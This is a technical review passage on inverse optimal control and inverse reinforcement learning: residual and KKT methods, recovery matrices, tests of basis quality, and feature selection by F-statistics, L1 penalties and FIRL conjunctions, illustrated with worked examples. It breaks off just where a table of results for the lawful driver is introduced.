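In the inverse problem, unlike in ordinary optimisation, the analyst has observed the position y but doesn't know the weights. Every gradient is therefore just a list of numbers, and the equations are linear in the weights and multipliers, as Bečanović sets out in his thesis. Deciding whether some non-negative weights that sum to one satisfy these equations is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even when it is large. Requiring the weights to sum to one rules out the objective that is zero everywhere.

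### Solving for the weights by least squares

Real behaviour almost never meets the conditions exactly. In 2011, Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd proposed choosing the weights and multipliers that minimise the sum of squares of the residual, which is whatever is left over on the left-hand side. The method is attractive because it needs only one least-squares calculation and doesn't compute an optimal movement.

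For the tent at (1.5, 0), the squared residual is (1.5 − 2a)² + 16a², with a minimum of 1.8 at a = 0.15. But the best spot for someone with a = 0.15 is (0.30, 0.41), which is 127 metres from the tent, and another weighting has a best spot much closer to it.

| How the analyst chooses the weights | a | Predicted spot | Distance from the tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest residual | 0.15 | (0.30, 0.41) | 127 m |
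| Smallest residual, with f₂ in units ten times smaller | 0.06 | (0.11, 0.19) | 140 m |
| Smallest distance | 0.65 | (1.30, 0.88) | 90 m |

The residual measures slope rather than distance. The tap's cost is steep north of the tent, so the least-squares method gives it a low weight. Expressing that cost in units a tenth the size multiplies its numbers by ten. This does not change what anyone could want, but it changes the weights the method chooses and the spot they predict.

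A residual has no natural scale, because multiplying both costs by ten multiplies the residual by ten without moving any optimum. Even with fixed units, the slope can be small far from the minimum of a shallow cost and large near the minimum of a steep one. An analyst who gets a residual of 1.3 therefore can't tell from that number whether the basis is nearly right or hopeless.

### Comparing the methods when the basis is right and when it is not

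In *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2013), Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl extended the residual method to continuous movement and compared it with three methods that repeatedly compute an optimal trajectory. The first is the margin method of Abbeel and Ng. The second, by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, requires a wider margin over trajectories that differ more from the demonstration. The third, by Mombaur, Truong and Laumond, is a nested search like the one in the reaching study.

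The simulations used a linear system with quadratic costs (the regulator), a steered unicycle, and an elastic rod held at both ends. The rod's objective is its elastic energy, which its shape locally minimises, and the unknown weights are its stiffnesses. For each system, the researchers ran 50 trials with random boundary conditions. In every trial, each method received one noise-free trajectory and exactly the right basis functions. The table gives the average error in the weights, on a scale where the weight vector has length at most one.

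| Method | Regulator | Unicycle | Elastic rod | Computing time, regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mombaur and colleagues | 0.070 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 280 s |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 68 s |
| Ratliff and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 117 s |
| Residual | 0.00000006 | 0.00003 | 0.00004 | 4 s |

The residual method does much better than the others, although the conditions suit it perfectly. All four methods reproduced the trajectories fairly well. Abbeel and Ng's method had a squared trajectory error of only 0.008, even though it got the rod's weights almost completely wrong. Their guarantee allows for this, but it means that weights that reproduce the behaviour may not explain it.

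Johnson and colleagues then made the basis imperfect. They added a mixture of waves in the state and the control to the true cost, left it out of the basis given to the four methods, and varied its size. As the added cost shrank, the residual method's trajectory error kept falling on the regulator and the unicycle, while the iterative methods' errors levelled off. When the added cost was large, all the methods got worse, and the residual method did about as well as the others. On the rod, every method stopped improving at some point because the software that computed the rod's shape stopped before it had fully converged.

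This is mildly reassuring, since a small gap in the basis produced only a small error in the predicted movement. But the researchers used a single set of boundary conditions per system and compared the predictions with the same trajectory they had used for fitting. The experiment therefore does not show how well the substitute weights would predict movements from other starting points, where a missing term is likely to cause larger errors.

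### What noise does to a residual

Johnson's group assumed that the measurements are perfect and that any discrepancy arises because the agent is only approximately optimal. For human movement, it is often more accurate to assume that the agent is optimal and the measurements contain errors, since hip angles measured during walking can be off by several degrees.

The tent example shows how this biases the weights. Suppose that the camper always chooses (1, 0.8), the optimum for a = 0.5, but that each reading of her position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 30 metres in each direction. Averaged over many readings, the squared residual is 1.64(1 − 2a)² + 0.09[1 + (1 + 3a)²], which is smallest at a = 0.41. The second term comes from the errors, and it grows as the steep tap cost is given more weight. The method therefore underestimates that weight however many readings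 the analyst collects. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. Minimising the distance between predicted and measured positions would give 0.5 in the long run, because the errors average out.

Measurement error is a bigger problem with movement data, since many costs depend on accelerations or torques. At 100 samples per second, computing acceleration from neighbouring samples without smoothing turns an error of 0.1° in each angle into an error of about 2,400°/s². In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) cite earlier work in which noise of 0.1° caused large errors in both the weights and the trajectories obtained with the residual method. They argue that nobody should use the method in its present form, and note that, despite its popularity, researchers have rarely checked whether the model reproduces the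 movement when given the recovered weights.

Their alternative keeps the KKT conditions but imposes them only on a trajectory close to the measured one, which it searches for along with the weights. The measured trajectory doesn't have to meet the conditions, so it can be noisy. In principle the nested search does the same thing, but the new method replaces its two levels with a single optimisation, which cut the average time from 8.2 to 0.55 seconds in their tests.

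They tested it on a simulated two-joint arm making one 1.2-second movement, with five costs taken from the reaching literature and noise of 0.1° to 10° in each joint. The error in the recovered trajectory grew steadily with the noise. At some noise levels the trajectory matched well but the weights did not, which they attribute to correlated costs such as joint velocity and joint jerk. The method therefore handles noise much better than ambiguity about which costs produced the movement. The experiment gives little evidence about how the method handles a wrong basis, because they generated the movement from the same five costs they gave the method. They also left out inequality constraints. The KKT conditions alone don't guarantee a minimum, so the method could return a saddle point, although this didn't happen in their simulations.

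### The recovery matrix

Analysts often see only part of a movement. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) worked out when a segment is enough to determine the weights. Their method can also be used to test the basis.

An operator moves a cart towards a mark. The cart starts 13 metres away and stands at 5, 2 and then 1 metre after steps of −8, −3 and −1. The candidate costs are half the squared distance from the mark after each step, with weight w₁, and half the squared length of each step, with weight w₂. Now imagine changing one step by a tiny amount. The cost of the step itself changes in proportion to w₂ times the step. Every later position shifts by the same amount, so the distance cost changes in proportion to w₁ times the sum of those positions. The cost of whatever happens after the recording changes too, at an unknown rate λ.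 If the movement is optimal, these changes cancel, which gives one equation per step:

8w₁ − 8w₂ + λ = 0

3w₁ − 3w₂ + λ = 0

w₁ − w₂ + λ = 0.

The coefficients on the left form the recovery matrix. The equations hold only if w₁ = w₂ and λ = 0, so the operator weights distance and effort equally and has no further costs to consider after the recording.

The general construction starts from the KKT conditions for the whole trajectory, in which the laws of motion are constraints with a set of multipliers at each moment. Jin's group take the equations for the observed segment and eliminate all the multipliers except those just after its end, which carry the influence of the unseen future. For a system with n state variables and m controls, r candidate terms and l samples, the result is

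H · (w, λ) = 0,

where H has ml rows and r + n columns. Its rank is the number of independent equations that it contains.

| Rank of H | Consequence |
|---|---|
| r + n | Only zero weights satisfy the equations, so the basis lacks something |
| r + n − 1 | A single solution fits, up to a common factor |
| Lower | Several different solutions fit |

Jin and colleagues prove that if the candidate set contains all the terms of the true cost and the rank is r + n − 1, the solution gives the true weights up to a common factor and a weight of exactly zero for every irrelevant candidate. For example, if the analyst of the cart had also included the fourth power of the distance as a candidate, the same three steps would have given it a weight of zero.

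In the cart example, r + n is 3. If the operator had left the cart at 2 metres instead of making the last step, the three equations would be 9w₁ − 8w₂ + λ = 0, 4w₁ − 3w₂ + λ = 0 and 2w₁ + λ = 0. Their only solution is w₁ = w₂ = λ = 0, so the rank is 3 and the two costs cannot explain the movement. Perhaps the operator dislikes making very short moves, which neither cost covers.

The segment has to be long enough that an unsuitable basis could fail the test. The first two steps alone recover the equal weights correctly, but they give two equations in three unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution, whatever the operator did. The rank condition also does not restrict the signs of the weights, so a solution may contain negative ones.

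If the system meets a mild condition, adding observations never lowers the rank, so a longer recording can resolve ambiguity caused by too little data. But if two different combinations of candidates make the whole trajectory optimal, the rank stays below r + n − 1 however long the recording is, and the ambiguity remains. Jin's group acknowledge that a longer list of candidates makes this more likely.

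They tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm whose true cost was a weighted sum of the squared torques. With only the two correct terms and a little noise, it needed an average of 101 of the 2,000 samples and got the weights right to within 0.2%. When they added four irrelevant candidates (the third and fourth powers of the torques), it needed 414 samples and the error rose to 0.3%. These are good results, though the irrelevant candidates were fairly easy to tell apart from the true terms. Joint acceleration and joint jerk would be a harder test.

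Accounting for what happens after the recording also affects the recovered weights. In a linear system with true weights of 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169, a residual method that left this out was given only the later part of the movement. Its estimates settled at 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 and stayed there until the recording reached the end of the movement. The recovery matrix gave the correct weights after about 20 samples.

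With noisy data, however, the matrix almost always has full rank, even if the basis is right. Jin's group therefore look at its singular values, which measure how far the matrix is from losing rank. They accept the weights once the second-smallest singular value is at least 100 times the smallest. This ratio is a sensible way to decide when there is enough data, but it is a poor test of the basis, because it can be small either when two weightings fit almost perfectly or when none fits. The smallest singular value would distinguish these cases, but it is a residual, and the analyst again has no natural scale for judging it.

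### Distance to the nearest behaviour that the basis can explain

Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, avoid this difficulty by measuring distance in the space of behaviour. They collect every behaviour x that is optimal for at least one weighting of the basis:

G = {x : x minimises Σ αⱼfⱼ for some weights αⱼ ≥ 0 with Σ αⱼ = 1}.

The score of the basis for an observation y is the squared distance from y to the nearest member of this set:

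p* = min ‖y − x‖² over all x in G.

If p* is zero, some weighting explains the observation perfectly, and the linear program described earlier can establish this. If p* is large, no weighting explains the observation even approximately, and a different basis is needed.

For the tent, setting the gradient of (1 − a)f₁ + a f₂ to zero gives the best spot for each weight a:

x(a) = (2a, 4a/(1 + 3a)).

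As a goes from 0 to 1, this point traces a curve from the gate to the tap, and G is that curve. The point (1, 0.8) lies on it, so p* is zero there. For the tent at (1.5, 0), p* is the minimum of (2a − 1.5)² + [4a/(1 + 3a)]², which is about 0.82, at a ≈ 0.65. The tent is about 90 metres from the nearest spot that any weighting of gate and tap could explain. If the tent's position is accurate to within a few metres, measurement error cannot account for this distance.

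Expressing a cost in different units changes a residual but not p*, because the same points remain optimal for some weighting. However, p* depends on the units of the behaviour. This is not a problem for positions in a field, but if a trajectory combines angles and torques, the analyst has to decide how many degrees count as much as one newton-metre.

### Bounding a distance that is hard to compute

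With two costs, one can plot the curve and inspect it. With more costs, finding the nearest point of G is generally difficult, because G can bend and a local search may stop at a point that is not the nearest. Bečanović and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on p*.

The upper bound on the distance from the observed behaviour to G is easy to compute. Any weighting yields an optimal behaviour in G, and the nearest member of G can be no further away than that one. A local search over the weights tightens the bound. The errors in the reaching study are upper bounds of this kind, so they could not show by themselves that the basis was inadequate.

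We get the lower bound by solving an easier problem. For the tent, the conditions for an optimum are x₁ = 2a and x₂ + 3ax₂ = 4a. The product ax₂ makes the problem hard because both factors are unknown. If we replace it with a new variable v, and drop the requirement that v equal ax₂, the conditions become linear. We can still require v ≤ a, which holds for the real product because x₂ never exceeds 1 on the curve. Then x₂ = 4a − 3v ≥ a, so every point allowed by the easier problem lies on or above the straight line from the gate to the tap. The squared distance from the tent to that line is 0.45. The easier problem allows every point of G, along with many others, so p* is at least 0.45.

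Even this crude bound proves that no weighting comes within 67 metres of the tent. Together with the upper bound, it places p* between 0.45 and 0.82 without plotting the curve.

For quadratic costs and linear constraints, the general method works the same way. It puts all the products of unknowns into one matrix M and requires M to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of true products is. It also imposes other inequalities that true products must satisfy, for instance that the product of two different weights is at most ¼. It drops the requirement that M have rank one, the condition that would make its entries true products. The resulting problem is convex, so software can solve it reliably. If the solution still has rank one, the lower bound equals p*.

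In their main numerical example, the researchers took a point in the plane and five quadratic costs, and added random noise to the point to make 100 observations. They then calculated the average distance from the observations to G according to each method.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 3.78 |
| Exhaustive search (true distance) | 4.09 |
| Local search over the weights | 4.09 |
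| Weights from the residual method | 6.98 |

The lower bound is within 8% of the true distance. The residual method's weights predict points that are 71% further away than necessary, so relying on them would make the basis look considerably worse than it is. In a second example, with three costs and a constrained region in three dimensions, the residual method also gives a point far from the nearest one. The researchers describe both as toy examples and left human data to later work.

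They suggest that the analyst first try the fast residual method. If its error is not practically zero, the analyst computes the lower bound and compares it with the largest acceptable error. A lower bound above that limit rules out the basis, because no choice of weights can bring the error within the limit. If the lower bound is below the limit and the upper bound is above it, the test is inconclusive.

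### Why a small distance proves little

A large p* is a reason to reject a basis, but a small p* doesn't show that the basis is right. Adding a term can never increase p*, because the old explanations remain available with a weight of zero on the new term, and a basis with enough terms can explain any behaviour. Suppose the basis consists of the squared distances to the four corners of the field. The optimum is then a weighted average of the corners, and every spot in the field is such an average, so p* is 0 wherever the camper puts her tent.

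The same problem arises on a smaller scale when someone tries to repair a basis by adding a cost. Suppose the basis includes a third cost besides the gate and the tap, f₃(x) = ½‖x − (2, 0)‖², which grows with distance from a friend's tent at (2, 0). Weights of 0.25 on the gate and 0.75 on the friend make (1.5, 0) optimal, and p* falls from 0.82 to zero. The friend may well be the reason she camped there, but other third costs also bring p* to zero. One is a cost centred on (1.5, −1), perhaps a good view of a lake, with weights of 1/16 on the gate, 3/16 on the tap and 12/16 on the view. Another is a cost centred on (1.5, 0), which amounts to supposing that she wanted to camp exactly where she camped. These explanations make different predictions if the friend moves to another part of the field.

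To fit the observation, a new term only needs a slope at (1.5, 0) that cancels some combination of the existing slopes. This rules out some candidates, such as a second cost centred on the gate, but leaves infinitely many others.

A single observation is also a lenient test. If an analyst calculates p* separately for each of 100 movements, each movement can have its own weights, and a basis could pass every time even if no single set of weights fits them all. Treating all the observations as one long vector forces them to share weights, but makes the problem much larger.

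The size of the matrix M is already a difficulty. The simulated reach has 240 unknowns, from 120 samples of two joint angles. With five costs, M would have 246 rows and columns and more than 30,000 distinct entries, before counting any inequality constraints. Tighter versions of the lower bound exist, but their size grows very fast.

Noise matters too, although less than it does for a residual. Even with a perfect basis, p* will usually be above zero, because random errors move the observation away from G. With 240 angles and an error of 1° in each, the squared errors add up to about 240, and changing the weights can absorb only a small part of that. An analyst should compare p* with the expected total error, not with zero.

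The most serious restriction for movement research is the requirement of convexity. The lower bound applies to quadratic costs with linear constraints, and a real arm has neither, since torques depend nonlinearly on the joint angles. For such a system, the KKT conditions may hold at a movement that is not optimal, and a local search still gives only an upper bound. Nobody has yet used this test to show whether the standard list of arm-movement costs is adequate.

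In his thesis, Bečanović says that choosing even a sufficiently good basis is an unsolved problem. The projection test can show that a basis needs another term, but not which one. Its inventors left it to future work to search for candidate terms that would reduce p*.

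## Selecting terms from a long list of polynomials

If nobody can tell which term a basis lacks, an analyst can start with far more terms than the objective is likely to need and use the data to discard most of them. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) does this with polynomials. The candidate terms are each state variable, its square, and the product of each pair. The analyst has to list the variables that describe the agent's state but doesn't need a theory of what the agent wants.

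### Why polynomials

With d state variables, there are d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates. A cart that balances a pole has four variables (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole), which gives 14 candidates. A simulated walking robot with 27 variables has 405, and adding third-order terms would raise the number to 4,059.

The argument for polynomials is about matching statistics. A learner that matches the expert's average value of every state variable has the same mean state s. The covariance of the states is

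cov(s) = E[ssᵀ] − E[s]E[s]ᵀ,

and the entries of ssᵀ are exactly the squares and products in the candidate set. So if the learner also matches the averages of those, its states have the same covariance as the expert's. In other words, the two sets of states have the same Gaussian approximation.

This proof concerns how closely the learner's behaviour resembles the expert's, and it doesn't require the expert's objective to be a polynomial. But the resemblance can be loose. Suppose a robot always passes a post at x = 0, half the time a metre to the left and half the time a metre to the right. Its position has mean 0 and variance 1. A learner could match both numbers with a Gaussian, which peaks at the post, and so regularly hit it.

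The guarantee also requires the whole candidate set. If the product of two variables is left out, their covariance is not guaranteed to match. The proof is therefore a reason to start from this list, but it doesn't show that a selection from it will be enough.

### Ranking candidates when the reward is unknown

The reward is unknown, so one cannot check how well each candidate predicts it, as one would in an ordinary regression. Baimukashev and his coauthors derive a substitute from the maximum-entropy model, in which the log probability of a trajectory is its total reward minus a constant. If they can estimate the probability of each expert trajectory, a feature that belongs in the reward should rise or fall with that probability.

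They first estimate how densely the expert's states cover each region, by placing a small Gaussian bump on every recorded state and averaging the bumps. This is called kernel density estimation. They multiply the densities of the states along a trajectory and use the logarithm of the product as the trajectory's label. For each candidate, they then compute the correlation r between its total along a trajectory and the label, across all N trajectories, and convert it to an F-statistic:

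F = (N − 2) r² / (1 − r²).

The candidates with the highest F go into the basis, and maximum-entropy IRL fits their weights. This last stage is slow because a reinforcement learning algorithm has to train a policy after every weight update. The ranking is fast, since it scores each candidate once and trains no policies.

### Scores on three control tasks

The researchers tested the method on three standard simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum up and holds it there, and the true reward penalises the squares of angle, angular speed and torque. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. In Acrobot, the agent loses 1 for every step until a two-link arm reaches a given height. The experts were policies trained on the true rewards. The table shows the average true reward over ten test runs for policies trained on each inferred reward.

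| Basis | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random selection | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Selected by F | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

Selecting terms is clearly better only on CartPole. On Pendulum it does about as well as the hand-picked features and the full set. The benchmark's scores on that task have a standard deviation of 88.7. If the other policies vary as much, an average of ten runs is typically off by about 28 points, so gaps of three or four points could easily be due to chance. On Acrobot, selection matches the full set, but the arm takes about 135 steps, compared with 74 for the benchmark.

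The hand-picked features are a weak baseline. The researchers chose them by trial and error, which they report was difficult, so the comparison depends on how well they chose.

The full set failed on CartPole even though it contains all the selected terms and the fitting procedure could have given the rest zero weight, so the fitting must have gone wrong. Baimukashev and colleagues suspect noise and spurious correlations. On Pendulum and Acrobot, the two sets scored about the same, but the selected features reproduced the distribution of the expert's states more closely.

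This is decent evidence that a shorter list makes the weights easier to fit, but hardly any evidence that the method finds the terms of the true objective. A true reward of 1 per step doesn't single out any polynomial in the cart's position or the pole's angle, so there was no correct selection to find.

### What the ranking can miss

The researchers multiplied the densities to avoid assumptions about unknown dynamics, but this treats the states in a trajectory as independent draws, which is also an assumption. The order of the states therefore makes no difference. Suppose an expert starts in state A or B with equal probability and then always alternates. The sequence ABAB has probability 1/2, but the product of its state probabilities is 1/16. The sequence AABB also gets 1/16, although the expert never produces it.

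In practice, the label measures how much of a trajectory lies in states that the expert visits often. This is a reasonable substitute for reward on Pendulum, where a good policy spends most of its time balancing upright. It would work badly for parcel delivery, where a courier might drive for an hour but complete the rewarded step, handing over the parcel, in ten seconds.

A follow-up from October 2024 corrects the formula. Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, also estimate the density of pairs of consecutive states, and use

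log P(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σ [log p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log p(sₜ)].

For ABAB, this gives the correct probability of 1/2. But the density now covers twice as many variables, 54 for the largest robot tested, and 150 trajectories are not much data for estimating it.

Scoring the candidates one at a time can also rank useful terms below irrelevant ones. Suppose the reward is a runner's lead over a rival, x − y, and the two positions have equal variance across trajectories and a correlation of 0.98. Even if the labels measured the reward perfectly, x and y would each have a correlation with it of only 0.1 in absolute value. With 200 trajectories, each would get an F-statistic of 2. An irrelevant candidate with a correlation of 0.3 would get nearly 20, although x and y together determine the reward exactly.

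The follow-up acknowledges that the ranking ignores interactions and argues that IRL accounts for them when it fits the weights, but IRL does so only for the terms the ranking keeps. Comparing whole sets of features would be safer. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) does this by weighing how well each set fits against how complex it is. But 14 candidates form 16,383 sets, so in practice someone has to choose which ones to compare.

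### A feature that never varies

The most worrying omission is a quantity that the expert always keeps at zero. For example, a delivery robot's true objective might give one collision the same weight as 1,000 units of energy and give left turns no weight. The expert never collides with anything.

| Trip | Label | Energy | Left turns | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | −10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
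| Expert 2 | −12 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | −14 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert 4 | −16 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Expert 5 | −18 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| **F, expert trips only** | | **24** | **1** | **undefined** |
| Bad trip | −18 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **F, all six trips** | | **0.44** | **0.92** | **1.33** |

Computing a correlation means dividing by the feature's standard deviation, which is zero for collisions. scikit-learn's *f_regression*, a widely used implementation of the test, sets the score to zero by default in this case. If the basis is limited to two terms, the highest-ranked are energy and left turns. The resulting reward has no collision term, so a robot trained on it would drive through a glass door if that saved energy.

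The fitting stage could have learned the collision penalty, because whenever a policy collided more often than the expert, the next update would have penalised collisions. But the ranking uses only the expert's trajectories, and the fitting stage can't restore a term that the ranking has dropped.

To reduce overfitting, the follow-up adds trajectories from a barely trained policy before ranking the candidates, and gives them labels drawn from the lowest tenth of the expert's labels. This could also get the collision term selected. In the table, adding one bad trip moves collisions from last place to first. It also moves energy from first to last, because the bad trip used little energy but still received a poor label. One bad trip in six is an extreme proportion, and with more expert trips the energy term would probably still be selected. The method also works only if the poor policy makes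 the relevant mistake.

*Inverse KKT* (Englert, Vien and Toussaint, 2017) treats constant features in the opposite way. It turns any candidate that has the same value in every demonstration into a constraint that the robot must satisfy exactly, and leaves only the remaining candidates for the cost function. This suits manipulation, where the distance between the hand and a door handle has to be zero while the door opens. It is too strict if a value was constant by accident, for instance because the demonstrator finished with the same wrist angle every time.

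Constraints can also be inferred from options the expert had but did not take. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from a known description of the task and looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. If the shortest route leads through a door that the expert never uses, forbidding that door makes the expert's detours more probable. Constraint inference has since become its own field, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) survey in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

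### Selection by a penalty on the weights

An older method selects the terms while it fits the weights. In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) wanted to learn cost functions for robot arms from demonstrations that need only be locally optimal. Their group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains in *Inverse Optimal Control* that it wanted to specify a broad set of basis functions.

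According to Englert and colleagues, the method samples trajectories around each demonstration and chooses weights that make the demonstration probable, with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Leaving aside the separate cost of the control commands, the objective for one demonstration τ* has the form

minimise −log [exp(−w·Φ(τ*)) / Σₖ exp(−w·Φ(τₖ))] + λ Σᵢ|wᵢ|,

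where Φ adds up the features along a trajectory, the sum over k covers the demonstration and its samples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A single weight shows why the L1 penalty removes terms. Suppose the weight would be a without a penalty, and the analyst minimises ½(w − a)² + λ|w|. The solution moves the weight from a towards zero by λ, or to exactly zero if |a| ≤ λ. With λ = 0.3, a weight of 2 becomes 1.7 and a weight of 0.2 becomes 0. A squared penalty of ½λw² would give 1.54 and 0.15, so both terms would stay. The L1 penalty can reduce a small weight to exactly zero because its slope stays the same however small the weight gets, while the slope of the squared penalty shrinks with the weight.

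Kalakrishnan's group used the method to learn cost functions for two problems. The first was choosing a posture for a robot arm with many joints, which can usually put its hand in the same place in many postures. The second was planning whole trajectories for grasping and manipulation, where a motion planner used the learned cost function. In some demonstrations, a person guided the arm to grasp a flashlight. The group reports better results than previous algorithms in high-dimensional settings.

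The L1 method has two advantages over the F ranking. It considers all the terms together, so it can keep both runners' positions if the penalty is mild enough. It also compares the demonstrations with sampled trajectories, so a feature that is constant in the demonstrations can still get a weight if it varies in the samples. But the penalty for keeping a term depends on the term's units, because the size of its weight does, whereas a correlation is the same in any units.

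Samples close to a careful demonstration may also contain no collisions. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) tested a 2010 forerunner of the method on a simulated point that had to move around obstacles. The forerunner failed to learn to avoid the obstacles from 20 noisy copies of the demonstration. They attribute this partly to two cost terms that work against each other, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the samples.

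Their own algorithm, a version of which the 2025 reaching study used, computes the best trajectory for the current weights at every step. Its early trajectories go straight through the obstacles, which provides the missing comparison. It needed only 14 trajectories for a simulated seven-joint arm with four boxes in its way and 37 cost features. However, this result is little evidence about L1 selection, because the researchers used no penalty in the arm simulation. Even the algorithm's usual penalty is on changes in the weights, so it limits how many change at once but doesn't make the final cost sparse.

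### Reading the selected terms

The October 2024 follow-up extends the candidates to third-order terms and tests them on four simulated walking robots. Policies trained on the selected terms scored higher than policies trained on hand-picked ones on all four robots, including 3,108 against 1,233 on Walker2d and 5,514 against 4,991 on HalfCheetah. They also beat two methods that learn a neural-network reward. The researchers did not compare the selected terms with the full candidate set, which was the comparison that mattered most on CartPole. The full set has 1,139 terms for Walker2d and the same number for HalfCheetah.

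The selected rewards have between 10 and 20 terms, which makes it possible to try reading one. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose true reward is forward progress minus a penalty on torque, the inferred reward is

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ − 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃.

Each variable is measured in standard deviations from its mean. The term 1.59s₈, where s₈ is forward speed, is easy to understand, and changing its weight had the expected effect. Doubling the weight raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the average to 0.09, although speeds varied widely within each run.

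The products are harder to interpret. A positive weight on s₁s₃ rewards the robot when both angles are above average or both are below. That could be part of its objective, or just a feature of how a body like this runs. Products also change the meaning of the simple terms. If s₁₁ is three standard deviations below its mean and the other variables are average, the total weight on forward speed is 1.59 − 1.71 = −0.12, so the reward penalises going faster.

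A product such as 2xy is much easier to interpret as part of a familiar expression. For example, −x² + 2xy − y² is the negative of the squared distance between x and y. But a method that ranks terms separately may keep the product and drop one of the squares.

Baimukashev and colleagues interpret the negative coefficients of s₂ and s₁₆ as penalties on the angular velocity of the joints, in line with the torque penalty in the true reward. The formula doesn't support this, because both variables appear only in products, so a higher s₂ increases the reward when s₆ is negative and s₀ is average. Also, s₂ is the angle of the back thigh in this simulator, not a velocity.

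## Building features out of simpler components

The products in the HalfCheetah reward are hard to read because they multiply continuous quantities. Products of yes/no features are much easier to read. If features A and B each equal 1 for yes and 0 for no, their product is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, which is the logical conjunction A ∧ B. In 2010 and 2013, two research groups used conjunctions to build a basis automatically. The analyst supplies simple components, and the method searches for the combinations needed to express the objective.

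### When every component is relevant and the list still fails

Suppose a driver minds speeding only when police are near. The reward is −1 for speeding near police and 0 otherwise. The analyst has put both conditions on the list.

| Speeding | Police near | True reward | Closest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| yes | no | 0 | −0.25 |
| no | yes | 0 | −0.25 |
| yes | yes | −1 | −0.75 |

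A weighted sum plus a constant has the form b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first row requires b = 0, the second then requires w₁ = 0 and the third w₂ = 0, so the sum gives 0 for the fourth row instead of −1. The least-squares fit penalises speeding on an empty road and driving past a police car at a legal speed equally. If the analyst adds the conjunction x₁x₂ with a weight of −1, the sum reproduces all four rows exactly.

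Adding every possible conjunction is not practical. Each component can appear in a conjunction, appear negated ("police not near") or be absent, so M components give up to 3^M conjunctions. One of the driving experiments below has 31 components, for which this limit is more than 600 trillion. Polynomials can be scored one by one, but there are far too many conjunctions for that, even without the many that are contradictory or redundant.

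### Features as the leaves of a tree

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, a method that searches for useful conjunctions. It starts with no features and alternates between two steps.

The first step finds a reward R that is consistent with the demonstrations and as close as possible to the span of the current features Φ:

minimise ‖R − Φw‖² over R and w, such that every demonstrated action is optimal under R.

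Most of the methods described so far keep the reward inside the span of the features and accept some mismatch with the behaviour. FIRL instead requires the reward to fit the demonstrations and lets it leave the span, so the places where R and Φw differ show where the features are too coarse. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably.

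The second step fits a regression tree to R. The fitting procedure repeatedly splits the states into two groups, each time by a single component, using the split that makes the rewards within each group as similar as possible. Every state in a final group, or leaf, gets that leaf's average reward. Levine and colleagues prefer the smallest tree whose averaged reward still agrees with the demonstrations. Each leaf then becomes a feature for the next round, equal to 1 for the states inside it and 0 for all others. A state reaches a leaf by passing a series of tests, so every leaf is a conjunction of components or their negations.

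For example, suppose a driver could have sped past a police car on three occasions, but once drove past it slowly, once sped along a road without police, and once drove slowly along a road without police. If we ignore later consequences and require the reward for each option she took to be at least 1 higher than the reward for speeding past police, the first step, which has no features yet, returns the smallest rewards that meet this requirement. These are 0.25 for each option she took and −0.75 for speeding past police.

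The tree might first divide the options by speed. Both slow options are worth 0.25, so that group needs no further division. The two fast options average −0.25, but giving them the same reward would contradict her second choice, so the tree divides them by whether police are near. The leaves are "slow", "fast ∧ no police" and "fast ∧ police". These features can express the rewards exactly, so the distance in the first step falls to zero and no further round is needed. The tree never splits on a component such as rain if the reward doesn't vary with it.

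Dividing by police first would have produced the leaves "no police", "slow ∧ police" and "fast ∧ police". The rewards would be the same, but someone reading the list of features would get a different impression of how the driver thinks.

### Lawful and outlaw drivers

Levine's group tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two artificial experts, a lawful driver and an outlaw. Both like speed, but the lawful driver does not speed in the right-hand lane, and the outlaw slows down near police cars. Each rule depends on a combination of conditions, and the methods received many irrelevant components.

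The comparison included Abbeel and Ng's method and the margin method of Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, both of which use the components unchanged. Levine and colleagues added a boosted version of the margin method in an online supplement. This version builds features by training small decision trees to distinguish states on the expert's path from states on the best path under the current reward. The table gives the results for the lawful driver.

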